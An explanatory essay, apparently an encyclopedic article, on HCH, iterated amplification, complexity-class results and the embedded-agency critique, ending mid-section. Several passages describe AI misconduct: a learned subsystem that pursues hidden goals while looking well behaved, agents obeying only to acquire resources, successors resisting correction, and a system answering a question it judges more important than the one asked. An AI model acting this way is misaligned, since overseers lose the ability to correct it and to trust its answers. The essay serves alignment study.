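# HCH, embedded agency and real agents that work by dividing tasks

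## What HCH, iterated amplification and embedded agency mean

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined process for answering questions. A person receives a question and can ask a machine other questions before replying. The machine answers exactly as that person would if they could consult the machine too. Asking the machine therefore amounts to asking a copy of oneself, who can ask further copies, and so on. Nobody could build such a machine, but HCH serves as a standard, a precise description of what a person would conclude with far more thinking than one person can do.

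Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want), first posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016. He republished it on the forum LessWrong under his user name, paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He described HCH as the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

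HCH is also the ideal that a training method called iterated amplification is meant to approach. In that method, a person and several copies of an AI model answer a question together, the model is trained to give the joint answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Embedded agency is a separate line of research, on agents that are physically part of the world they act on. It is relevant to HCH because Christiano's definition covers only questions and answers, not the bodies, computers and surroundings that would have to produce them.

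### The recursion and how it ends

In Christiano's post the person has a name, Hugh. Write h(q, M) for the answer that Hugh gives to a question q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which

M(q) = h(q, M), for every question q.

M appears on both sides of the equation, which looks circular. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked where the recursion ends. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the Hugh he consults. If the real Hugh does not ask the machine, it goes unused.

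Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that the result depends on what Hugh passes on. If Hugh forwards each question word for word, he builds an infinite tower in which nobody does any work, but if he answers what he can and splits harder questions into easier parts, he gets answers back. Kennaway then generalized this condition, saying that Hugh should ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, on some scale that does not go down forever. Every chain of consultations then reaches, after finitely many steps, a question that Hugh can answer without help. The definition does not force Hugh to follow this policy, and where he does not, more than one machine may satisfy the equation.

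For example, suppose Hugh can add at most two numbers per visit, and someone asks him for the sum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. A node is a copy of Hugh answering one question.

| Level | Nodes | What each node receives | What each node does | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | eight numbers | asks for the sum of each half, adds the two answers | 9 + 22 = 31 |
| Middle | 2 | four numbers | asks for the sum of each half, adds the two answers | 4 + 5 = 9 and 14 + 8 = 22 |
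| Bottom | 4 | two numbers | adds them without help | 4, 5, 14 and 8 |

The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes, and each performs one addition. The "size" of a question is the length of its list, which halves at every level until it is short enough for Hugh to add up alone. A list of 2^k numbers requires k levels and 2^k − 1 nodes, so a list of about a million numbers requires only 20 levels but about a million nodes.

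Most questions don't split in half so neatly. Vaniver's own example was a mathematical conjecture. The top node cannot prove it but works out that three lemmas would be enough, and asks for a proof of each one separately. The node that receives the first lemma may ask for three smaller ones, and so on until some node far down finds a proof and sends it back up. A node that gets stuck can reply that it made no progress, and the node above can try another route. Nodes can also pass down a record of the questions asked so far, so that a later node can tell when the argument has become circular. The tree can be very wasteful, because separate branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

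### Which human, and how much time

Rafael Harth pointed out in a later comment on the post that HCH is a family of processes with two parameters, and wrote them as the subscripts h and t. The letter h stands for the human and t for the time each node has.

Both matter in the addition example. Hugh would need fewer nodes if he could add three numbers per visit. But if he never thought of halving the list, he could not sum it, however many copies of himself he had. One common choice for t is an hour, though *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives each worker 15 minutes. This review of such schemes comes from Ought, an organisation that gathered data on how people break tasks down.

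The time limit at each node covers only Hugh's own thinking, not the work of the copies he consults. Ought explains that if consultations took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the minutes allotted to the top node, and there would be no point in consulting anyone.

Neither parameter limits the size of the tree, so a version that somebody could run needs further limits. The commenter cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, one day per node and ten queries per node. That tree contains 1,111,111,111 nodes, or about three million years of one person's days. Ought instead caps the total number of calls to the human and lets each node pass part of its remaining budget to the nodes it consults. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget has no bound.

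### Weak and strong HCH

In the process described so far, called weak HCH, each node receives one question, consults other nodes, returns one answer and then stops existing. Anything one node learns from another has to fit into a question or an answer, which is a tight restriction. In the addition example, the top node has to read the whole list before it can split it. Hugh can easily do this with eight numbers, but he would run out of time with a million. Ought makes the same point with the task of sorting a million elements.

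One remedy is a pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A node can open the label to see the data, or pass the label on without looking. Hugh could then ask a copy for the sum of the first half of list #1 without reading the list.

Strong HCH extends the idea from data to nodes. In Ought's account, which it credits to a separate post by Christiano called *Strong HCH*, a node that consults a copy gets back an answer and a pointer to that copy in the state it has now reached, so the node can ask a follow-up question. A copy who has read a difficult chapter can keep answering questions about it, whereas weak HCH would need a fresh copy to read the chapter each time. Old pointers stay valid, so a node can return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue as if the later exchange had never taken place.

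*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, distinguishes weak from strong HCH a little differently. In Zhu's version of strong HCH, the nodes can communicate directly with each other and can read and write a shared external memory. His example is a Hugh who knows no calculus and has to work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks weak HCH would struggle because the knowledge has nowhere to build up. In strong HCH, it could accumulate in the shared memory while individual nodes come and go.

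In both accounts, nodes in strong HCH can share work by more than a single question and answer, but the accounts differ on memory. Ought prefers data that nobody can alter after writing it, because every node's job is then simply to return whatever most helps the node that asked. Writable shared memory lets a node change something that affects a distant part of the tree, which makes its job harder to state. The accounts also differ on what the additions make possible. Zhu says that strong HCH can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, and so escapes limits that come from the structure of weak HCH. According to Ought, recursion with pointers to data is already enough for that.

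People also use "HCH" to mean different things. Zhu reported that most people meant weak HCH by the unqualified acronym, while Christiano had come to mean strong HCH.

### Iterated amplification, step by step

Since no one can employ a billion copies of Hugh, iterated amplification uses a trained model in their place. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that a single human can neither perform nor judge well, such as designing a transit system. These tasks have no known answers to train on and no expert to imitate, so the method builds its training signal from answers to easier questions.

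Call the human H and the model X. The team of H and several copies of X is the amplified system, which they write Amplify^H(X). Training consists of four activities that run side by side:

1. H receives a question and asks X a helpful subquestion. X answers, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H writes a final answer. The transcript goes into a record.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict what H does: which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. It can then stand in for H, which saves a great deal of human labour.
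3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions together, and each question goes into storage with its answer.
4. X learns to give those stored answers directly, with no subquestions.

Producing the better answers is amplification. Training X to give them in one step is distillation.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets nonsense answers to every subquestion and the team succeeds only where H needs no help. X learns those easy answers, and H can then give it the easy parts of slightly harder questions. The team's answers improve, and X learns those too. Zhu compares the cycle to two steps forward (amplification) and one step back (distillation), because the newly trained model is stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the team it learned from. The method depends on the assumption that, at every stage, a human directing several copies of X can do better than one copy alone,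 even if only slightly and inefficiently.

Suppose, in the addition example, that distillation works perfectly. In the first round H adds pairs without help, and X learns to add pairs. In the second round H splits a list of four numbers into two pairs, gives them to X and adds the results, and X learns to sum four numbers. In the third round X learns to sum eight. After n rounds X can sum 2^n numbers, and each round corresponds to one level of the tree.

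Christiano and colleagues trained a model on a task with the same structure, using a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. A function f assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the task is to add up f over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0. The algorithm fills the first blank (\*) with a 0, then with a 1, asks for the sum in each case and adds the two replies. A pattern with three blanks matches eight strings, so fully expanding the question gives the tree of 1 + 2 + 4 nodes again, with the eight values of f below it.

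HCH is a fixed point of amplification, meaning that a further round would not change it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats amplification as an operator, a rule that turns one answerer into another. For any model M, Amp(M) is the procedure in which the human answers a question with access to M. Training pushes M to imitate Amp(M). If M comes to give the same answer as Amp(M) to every question, it has reached a fixed point, and it answers each question exactly as the human would with access to M. In the earlier notation, M(q) = h(q, M) for every q, which is the equation that defines HCH.

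According to Hubinger, training leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The addition example shows why some such limit is necessary. After n rounds, X can handle lists of up to 2^n numbers, so no finite number of rounds is enough for every list.

It would also be a mistake to picture a tiny tree of Hughs inside the finished model. The tree is scaffolding for producing training data, and Christiano and colleagues expect the model to find its own way to the answers, perhaps by shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. To approach HCH is to give the answers that HCH would give. (Christiano's original post also defines variants for real algorithms, among them HCHᴾ, in which a prediction algorithm P takes the place of perfect imitation.)

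### Agents inside their world

Embedded agency starts from a different puzzle, which is what it means for a physical thing to pursue a goal in a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the puzzle with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and the only thing he might be unsure of is which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

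Emmy, the embedded agent, is part of her environment. Unlike someone playing a video game, she has no controller and no function that takes her choices as input, and her decisions are facts about the environment. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can examine and alter herself. The world may contain other copies of her.

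Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is a good theoretical account of Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency" who is separate from his environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each program q a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

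Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" because they are assumed to be separate from their world. This separation is also called the Cartesian boundary, and only defined inputs and outputs cross it. HCH as Christiano defined it has such a boundary around every node, where a question comes in and an answer goes out. The copies are perfect, and no time passes for the asker while they work.

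Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties that arise without a boundary between an agent and its environment into four areas, which they regard as views of a single problem.

One question in decision theory is how an embedded agent can choose at all. The usual method is to compute the reward each action would bring and take the best action. This can fail for an agent that knows its own program and can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. If it is certain to take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the expected value of taking the $5 is zero divided by zero. An agent that acts on proofs can do worse. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements concerning their own provability, implies that one simple agent of this kind will, given enough time, prove that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and taking the $10 bill yields nothing. The agent therefore takes the $5. The proof is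 valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic a false premise implies anything. It is also unclear whether an agent should reason as though its choice determined what an identical agent does.

Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside the agent that uses them. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that observations contradict. Emmy cannot store even one such hypothesis, so her set does not include the true one, and many of the usual guarantees no longer hold. She is uncertain about logic as well as facts, because she lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what she knows. She may also discover that the concepts she used to define her goal do not match the structure of the world.

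The problem of robust delegation arises when an agent builds a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. Each has all the power in one sense, the builder because it decides exactly what to build and the successor because it is so much more intelligent. The builder needs assurance that the successor will not use its intelligence against it, while the successor has to learn and respect the goals of a builder that is slower, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Part of the problem is corrigibility, which means that the successor allows its builder to correct it even when it has some incentive to resist. An agent that improves itself, or merely learns over time, faces a version of the same problem with its later self.

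Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the agent's goals. An agent that wants to save the world may create a subsystem to make money. If that subsystem cares only about money, it may propose plans that look profitable but would wreck the world. Such subsystems can also arise by accident. A search through a large enough space of possible solutions may find one that runs its own search, pursues its own goals, and has reason to look well behaved while doing so. It remains an open question how to get the benefits of powerful search without producing such adversaries.

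People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about the value of HCH. Some see it as a precise description of careful human judgment that is unattainable in practice but gives training methods a definite target. Others object, on embedded-agency grounds, that HCH puts every node behind a Cartesian boundary and so assumes away the problems that an agent in the real world would have to solve. Those who take an engineering view see HCH mainly as a pattern for dividing work among limited workers, and judge it by how well systems that use the pattern perform.

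## The case for HCH as a reference point

Nobody will ever run HCH, so any value it has must come from reasoning about it. Its supporters start from the problem that anyone training an AI system on questions no human can answer has to decide what a good answer would be. "Whatever a sensible person would say after enough careful thought" is a natural standard, but it is too vague to check answers against. HCH replaces that phrase with a definite process, which people can criticize in detail.

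### Considered judgment

Christiano worked out an earlier version of the idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*. To define his considered judgment about a question Q, he imagines spending a few days on Q with all the usual tools. He can write programs, run experiments and talk to a friend. He also has an oracle that answers any other question Q′ with his considered judgment about Q′, defined in the same way.

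Let J be the oracle's function, and let R[J] be the function that maps each question to the answer he would give with J's help. J reflects his considered judgment if J = R[J]. Further reflection then changes nothing, and he has reached what he calls a reflective equilibrium. HCH is defined by the same equation, except that here the person at each node has a few days and better equipment.

Christiano expects good answers because he thinks there is at least one good strategy for using the oracle, and that people can find it. His clearest example is chess, where such a strategy would let a mediocre player judge positions perfectly. To decide whether White can force a win, Christiano asks the oracle, for each of White's possible moves, whether White wins from the resulting position. If any answer is yes, White can force a win. He can recognize checkmate without help, so by induction every answer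 is correct, provided he takes care with drawn games, where positions can repeat and the questions can become circular.

For questions without such a structure, he could still compare every option, so to find the best design he would only need to tell which of two designs is better. He could also ask how to approach a question, or what he has overlooked. He thinks the process could arrive at a physical theory as good as contemporary physics.

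Christiano also gives reasons for doubt. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and an adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too. An adult with a few days might fail for the same reason. Christiano replies that adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the answer. He thinks there is a good chance, though he does not prove it, that people past some threshold can reach right answers that the child never could, a property he calls universality. Without such a threshold, the child's failure suggests that the adult will fail as well, although Christiano would still expect the adult's considered judgment to be much wiser than their unaided judgment.

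The equation can also have bad solutions. If some answer V led everyone who read it to write V again, V would satisfy J = R[J] too. He is less worried about missing facts. Someone without the evidence can't work out the weight of Mars by reflection alone, but if a machine needs that fact and asks what to do, "run an experiment" is the right answer.

Later, paulfchristiano called HCH the best precise specification of enlightened judgment he knew. That claim is comparative, so finding a flaw in HCH is not enough to refute it. A critic has to offer another definition that is as precise and has fewer flaws, or show that HCH's flaws are bad enough to mislead anyone who aims at it.

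### One question becomes three

"Can we trust the answers of this trained system?" is hard to approach directly. With HCH as the standard, it separates into three questions:

1. Would HCH's answers be good?
2. Would HCH be capable enough to be worth approaching?
3. Does a given training method produce a model that answers as HCH would?

The first two concern people and how they divide up problems. Nobody needs to know anything about machine learning to work on them.

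Christiano's attempt to implement considered judgment shows why the third is separate. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he assumes a very powerful prediction algorithm and a log of questions with their answers. When someone asks the machine a question, 99 times in 100 it predicts how the log would continue. The other time, he works through a training question himself and adds his answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, J = R[J] holds. If they are imperfect and the training questions are chosen at random, the scheme fails. Almost all random questions are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. He fixes this by drawing the training questions from the predictor's forecast of which questions come up while answering others. This changes the implementation without changing the definition of considered judgment.

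Hubinger used the same division in his 2020 comparison of proposals for safe advanced AI. He put four questions to each proposal:

- Outer alignment: would we like a model that really pursued the training objective?
- Inner alignment: does training produce such a model?
- Training competitiveness: could a developer with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work people want from advanced AI?

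One of the proposals is imitative amplification, the form of iterated amplification whose limit is HCH. Hubinger can therefore answer two of the four questions by looking at HCH alone.

To judge outer alignment, he asks whether HCH is aligned. The hopeful argument is that HCH consists entirely of humans, and the designers control what those humans do. The power to search for and select answers should therefore come from the people rather than from, say, ideas that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. He grants that the people could still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. To judge performance competitiveness, he asks whether HCH could solve the hard problems. The proposal fails if those problems require flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, but it should succeed if a person can always split a task that is too hard into easier ones. Only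 the kind of trained person who would supply the training data needs to be able to do this.

HCH does not settle inner alignment or training competitiveness. Inner alignment depends on what training does to the model. Hubinger guesses that imitating human language will be training competitive for tasks like general decision-making but not for fine motor control.

The first proposal in Hubinger's list has no such reference point. Developers would train agents by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in an environment that favours cooperation, honesty and following instructions, and then inspect the result. In the limit, this process produces whatever behaviour does best in the environment, which Hubinger thinks would be very hard to predict. Agents might follow instructions because they accept human correction, or because obedience helps them acquire resources. With HCH, a critic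 can at least describe a person at a node and say what would go wrong.

The answers to the first two questions still depend on each other. paulfchristiano noted that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests, and that it is unclear whether a prudent human can make the system both capable and likely to reflect those interests. He also doubted that every practical version would be as capable as the algorithm inside it. His intuition was that a version built on reinforcement learning probably could be, but versions built on prediction or a betting market probably could not.

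### What counts as evidence about an imaginary process

HCH does not explain anything that already exists, and nobody can observe a considered judgment and compare it with what HCH would have produced. People therefore use different kinds of evidence to assess it, depending on which of three things they take it to be.

Some treat HCH as a philosophical abstraction, a clean version of vague intuitions about good judgment. Two such intuitions are that an enlightened judgment draws on many perspectives and that it should not change without new information. The evidence for this version is how well it fits our intuitions in simple or familiar cases, where we have most reason to trust them. If two definitions fit equally well, the simpler one is better. HCH only has to match the intuitions that matter for telling a question-answering system what somebody really wants.

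HCH can also be read as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a definition but less concrete than a training method. People who read it this way assume that its answers would be good, and ask how closely anyone could approximate it and what that would require. Ought's experiments with people working on small pieces of a task are evidence on these questions, but not evidence that HCH would be aligned, and it would be unfair to fault them for that.

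HCH can also be read as a model of computation, in which the human is a component with fixed abilities and theorems serve as the evidence. Work that models HCH with reflective oracles is an example. The weakness of this reading is that nobody can formally specify a cooperative, reasonable human, so the theorems have to be about a stand-in.

### How much HCH could compute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced this kind of theorem. They proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. To estimate how far debate extends the judge's abilities, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve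 with a polynomial amount of memory, whereas a judge who assesses answers directly can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check.

Hubinger applied the method to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (both 2020). He makes strong assumptions. He assumes that the human H can reliably solve every problem in P (those solvable in polynomial time) and nothing harder, and that H can freely consult the model M, which can be arbitrarily powerful. He also assumes that training has reached its optimum, so M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q. A method "accesses" a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal M answer correctly. H need not be able to check the answer, and trusts it only because M is optimal.

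| Method | Class it accesses | Problems in the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the human alone | P | solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification with weak HCH | EXP | solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | solutions checkable in exponential time |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | solvable by any program that always halts |

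The results for HCH are lower bounds, so either version may be stronger than the table shows.

In the proofs, the tree simulates a Turing machine. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and an internal state. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes one in its place, moves the head by at most one cell and updates its state. In the simplest strategy, each question contains the entire tape, and the node works out one step and asks another node for the result from there. Christiano had already suggested doing long computations this way. But a node can read only a polynomial amount of text, which limits the tape to polynomial length, so this strategy can't solve problems outside PSPACE.

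To reach EXP, Hubinger had the nodes ask about one small part of the computation at a time:

- *What is the machine's state after step i, and which symbol is under its head?* The node asks the same question about step i − 1, asks for the symbols on either side of the head at that point, and applies the machine's rule.
- *Which symbol is j cells from the head after step i?* The node asks about step i − 1 to find out what the head wrote and where it moved. Either the head has just written on that cell, or the cell is unchanged and the node asks for its symbol at step i − 1, correcting the distance for the head's move.

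At step 0 the node knows the answer from the machine's starting position. The top node asks for the state at a step by which the machine must have halted.

This works because a question only has to contain the digits of i and j. Suppose the machine runs for 2^100 steps, which is about 1.3 × 10^30. Any step's number then has at most 31 digits. In general, a number that is exponential in the length of the input has polynomially many digits, so every question stays short enough to read. Each node also makes only a few queries.

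Strong HCH removes even this limit. A node can pass on pointers to the two halves of the tape and do one step without reading the rest, however long the tape has become. The tree can then simulate any machine that eventually halts, so it can solve every problem in R.

Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about how much this applies to real systems. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, whereas HCH at its optimum would, so nobody can build a system that reaches the optimum. If the arguments for safety apply only at the optimum, they do not show that any real system is safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments do not automatically carry over to real systems, and said that the guarantees would also need to hold short of the optimum. He did not think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals.

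A defender of the proofs compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions, which give some reason to trust the algorithm even though those conditions never hold. The same commenter thought it plainly wrong that humans can solve everything in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, while people have limited time. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a family that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

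The theorems show that a tree of limited workers can, in principle, do more than a single such worker. But they are weak evidence that people could split up a research problem, because each node in the proofs applies a mechanical rule to a few symbols, and somebody has already written the program. The proof for debate is more persuasive in this respect because the debaters narrow in on the point where they disagree, which is how people hope debate will work in practice.

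### Is HCH like one person thinking for a long time?

Supporters often describe HCH more loosely, as equivalent to a person who thinks for a very long time. In the comments on his post, Paul Christiano guessed that cousin_it's ten-level tree was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes can use pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out in reply that each node has only one day, which is not enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like.

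Other critics have asked why anyone should expect HCH to resemble a person thinking for a long time. A defender might reply with the example of choosing where to buy a house. A person with enough time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare them for safety, price and things to do. They could also divide the work among many copies of themselves, with each copy checking one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine those reports into an overall judgment of each neighbourhood, and still others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

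The example works because the features of a neighbourhood are easy to list and can be examined separately. Learning calculus is harder to divide because, as Zhu noted, knowledge has nowhere to build up in weak HCH. When pressed, some defenders make only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. This may be enough for training, but it gives up the idea that the tree has the structure of one long train of thought. Without that idea, "enlightened judgment" loses some of its appeal, because people who trust long reflection usually imagine a single mind that remembers what it has learned.

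Long reflection may also not be a safe standard, because nobody knows what a person would believe or want after 10,000 years of thought. In HCH, each person at least works under close to ordinary conditions, spending an hour or a few days on one question.

### Other ways to define what a person wants

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an older attempt to specify what someone truly wants, is what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. CEV has these advantages by definition, but the definition gives no procedure for finding out what the person would want. HCH does give a procedure, specifying who asks whom and what counts as the answer, but its supporters have to argue that the result is unbiased or wise. A procedure is more useful for designing a training method, because a model can learn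 to imitate a process step by step but cannot imitate "having all the facts".

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", is a later proposal that also starts from a human who receives a question and writes an answer. A real person at a particular moment holds a one-gigabyte file containing a secret key, and some time later produces a one-gigabyte reply. An idealized reasoner then estimates what the person would have replied if the file had contained a question. The reply may describe a further process to run, typically the same person again with a different file, so the people inside decide how the work continues instead of following a fixed tree.

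QACI has to pick out a physical person in a physical world, whereas HCH takes the human as given, as a function from questions to answers. QACI also differs from HCH in that its final reply is a utility function, a rule that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI takes the action with the highest expected score over the reasoner's hypotheses about the world.

One critic worried about that average because, if the reasoner gives 5% of its credence to hypotheses under which the reply is malicious, those hypotheses have some influence on every choice the AI makes. The critic suggested drawing a single hypothesis at random instead, which would give a 95% chance of a benign policy. HCH has its own problems, but it only outputs an answer, which a person can read and reject before anyone acts on it.

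### When a more important question comes up

Joe Collman's *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* raises a difficulty for debate that is separate from whether HCH could find the right answer. Suppose the judge cares about the consequences of the decision, and someone asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers "4". Bob offers an immediately usable plan to reduce the risk of human extinction, with a convincing argument that rewarding him would be best for the world. The judge has been told to pick the best answer to the question, but may pick Bob if they care enough about the world. Collman compares this to someone asking when to have lunch while the building is on fire.

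Collman argues that the judge's vote also trains the system, so a judge who could read Bob's plan and still vote for Alice may instead want to encourage the system to produce urgent information in future. Giving both the arithmetic and the plan isn't enough, because the length of an answer is limited and the arithmetic takes up room that Bob could use for something more valuable. Collman expects the trouble to begin once the system is better than its users at working out which question they should ask next. The users would then no longer have a machine that answers their questions, though Collman does not claim that it would be misaligned, and the world may be better off if the judge is right about what matters.

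Collman postponed discussing HCH to later work and thought the case there was less clear-cut. Nobody inside HCH is competing to persuade a judge, and the ideal process has no training signal for a node to influence. But a node is a person with values, and its answer has effects. In an extreme case, a node is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that the output "42" will save the world and any other output will doom it. A good person would write "42", and so would a perfect imitation of a good person.

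This is a much stronger objection to HCH as a definition of enlightened judgment *about a question* than as a description of what a good person would do. Most people would expect such a judgment to address the question, but HCH's output is whatever the person writes, for whatever reason they write it.

Supporters can reply that early systems only need to be modest research assistants. The designers could choose people who stick to their task and instruct them to do so, even when the task seems badly chosen. Writing about debate, Collman doubts that any human would keep to the rules whatever the stakes, or that we would want a system built on the values of someone who did. Every rule that stops the human from acting on their own judgment also weakens the argument for trusting HCH, which is that it does what the human would do.

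Collman also points to a danger for supervisors of such a system. If a well-aligned system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, supervisors can no longer treat an irrelevant answer as strong evidence that something has gone wrong, though a misaligned system can give irrelevant answers too.

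## The embedded-agency objection to HCH

HCH describes what a person would answer under conditions that no physical person or machine could meet. The embedded-agency objection is that these conditions, which supporters can regard as harmless simplifications, each remove a problem that an aligned system would have to solve in the real world. A model trained to answer as HCH would is a physical system with limited time and memory. It may run in many copies at once, and its answers can change the world they are about. HCH gives such a system no guidance on these problems, because none of them comes up inside the tree.

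Demski and Garrabrant describe the problems of embedded agents in general terms, so most of the links between those problems and the parts of HCH's definition are inferences, but a few writers have drawn some of them explicitly.

### Five things the definition assumes

HCH treats Hugh as a function h, which takes a question and a machine and returns an answer. A function has an exact input and output, but a physical person overhears conversations, gets tired, and communicates through tone of voice as well as writing. Demski and Garrabrant's first mark of an embedded agent is that it lacks well-defined input and output channels, and writing h assumes that Hugh has them. A function also has a value for every input, including questions nobody will ever ask Hugh and a machine that cannot exist. For the physical Hugh, each of those values is a claim about what would happen in a situation that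 never arises. How to reason about such counterfactuals is an open problem in decision theory, but HCH assumes that they all have answers.

Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on paulfchristiano's post that HCH also requires time to freeze for a person whenever they consult a subtree, so Hugh notices no delay however long the answer takes. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, each node has a day and ten queries. If every node could send out its ten questions at once, the tree would finish in about ten days, with over a billion people at work. If each question depended on the answer to the one before, only one copy could work at a time, and the top node would wait about three million years.

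Because of this, Hugh can ask for the result of a long calculation and rarely has to guess it. An embedded agent has to make such guesses all the time and decide when to stop thinking and act. For example, a perfect flood forecast that takes a month is useless to a town that will flood tomorrow. The freeze removes this part of logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to things that one could in principle work out. Harth noted the freeze, but the link to logical uncertainty is an inference.

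Consulting the machine also changes nothing except what Hugh knows, whereas a real model's calls pass through computers and networks that other people can observe. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an example of what can go wrong in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), although he does not apply it to HCH. A traffic map of New York recommends the quietest route. If enough drivers follow the recommendation, the route fills up and the map is wrong. Somebody could even read the map and close roads to falsify it. Wentworth suggests the map could do better by randomizing among several routes, as a player in a game mixes strategies. No node in HCH needs to do this, because the world cannot react to the tree while it works. The world can react once somebody acts on the top node's answer, and Hugh has to foresee that reaction without any help from HCH's definition.

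Nothing limits the size of the tree. If every node asks ten questions, the 81st level alone has 10^80 nodes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so its model of the world has to leave things out. Wentworth calls this abstraction, which means discarding information while keeping enough to predict what one cares about, and he thinks most problems of embedded agency reduce to it. A single Hugh faces the same problem, because he can only read so much in an hour. But when a summary is too coarse, he can send copies to examine everything it left out, so the tree as a whole never has to leave out a detail for lack of room.

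A commenter on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) compared HCH to AIXI, an ideal agent that is not part of any world it considers. The commenter's point was that both are abstract definitions for use in thought experiments. HCH also resembles AIXI in the size it assumes, since neither AIXI nor an unbounded tree would fit inside the worlds it reasons about.

Finally, every node is a copy of the same person at the same moment. When Hugh passes a question to a copy, the copy has exactly his goals, knowledge and mood, so he has little reason to fear betrayal. This removes most of the problem of robust delegation, which is about trusting a successor who is more intelligent or wants something different. The tree as a whole might still not pursue Hugh's goals, which is a question of subsystem alignment.

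Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, accepted part of this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He wrote that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment properties as that human, and called this the central idea that interested him in the proposal. He added that it was not obvious to him how fast those properties would fade as the imitation became less exact.

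### Copies that decide alike

Making every node the same person raises a new difficulty, because people who think alike also choose alike. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that have had the same experiences and run the same source code. They say that whether the first robot should act as though its decision controls both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Their example has two copies, so extending it to the nodes of HCH requires a small inference.

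In HCH, copies that receive the same question agree because M(q) = h(q, M). When Hugh chooses an answer to q, he in effect chooses it for every copy that receives q. To consider what would happen if he answered differently, he can imagine that h itself changes. Every node that receives q then changes too, and so may any node that relies on one of those answers. Imagining that only his own node changes contradicts the definition, because the machine would still give the old answer to q while Hugh gave a new one.

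This also matters when the questions are similar but not identical. Suppose Hugh is comparing twenty neighbourhoods and asks a separate copy to report on each. The questions differ only in the neighbourhood's name, so the copies will probably all approach them the same way. Hugh has 60 minutes to read the reports. Each copy can write a short report that takes three minutes to read or a thorough one that takes six.

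| What the copies write | Reading time | What Hugh can read in 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 short reports | 60 minutes | all of them |
| 1 thorough report and 19 short ones | 63 minutes | all but three minutes' worth |
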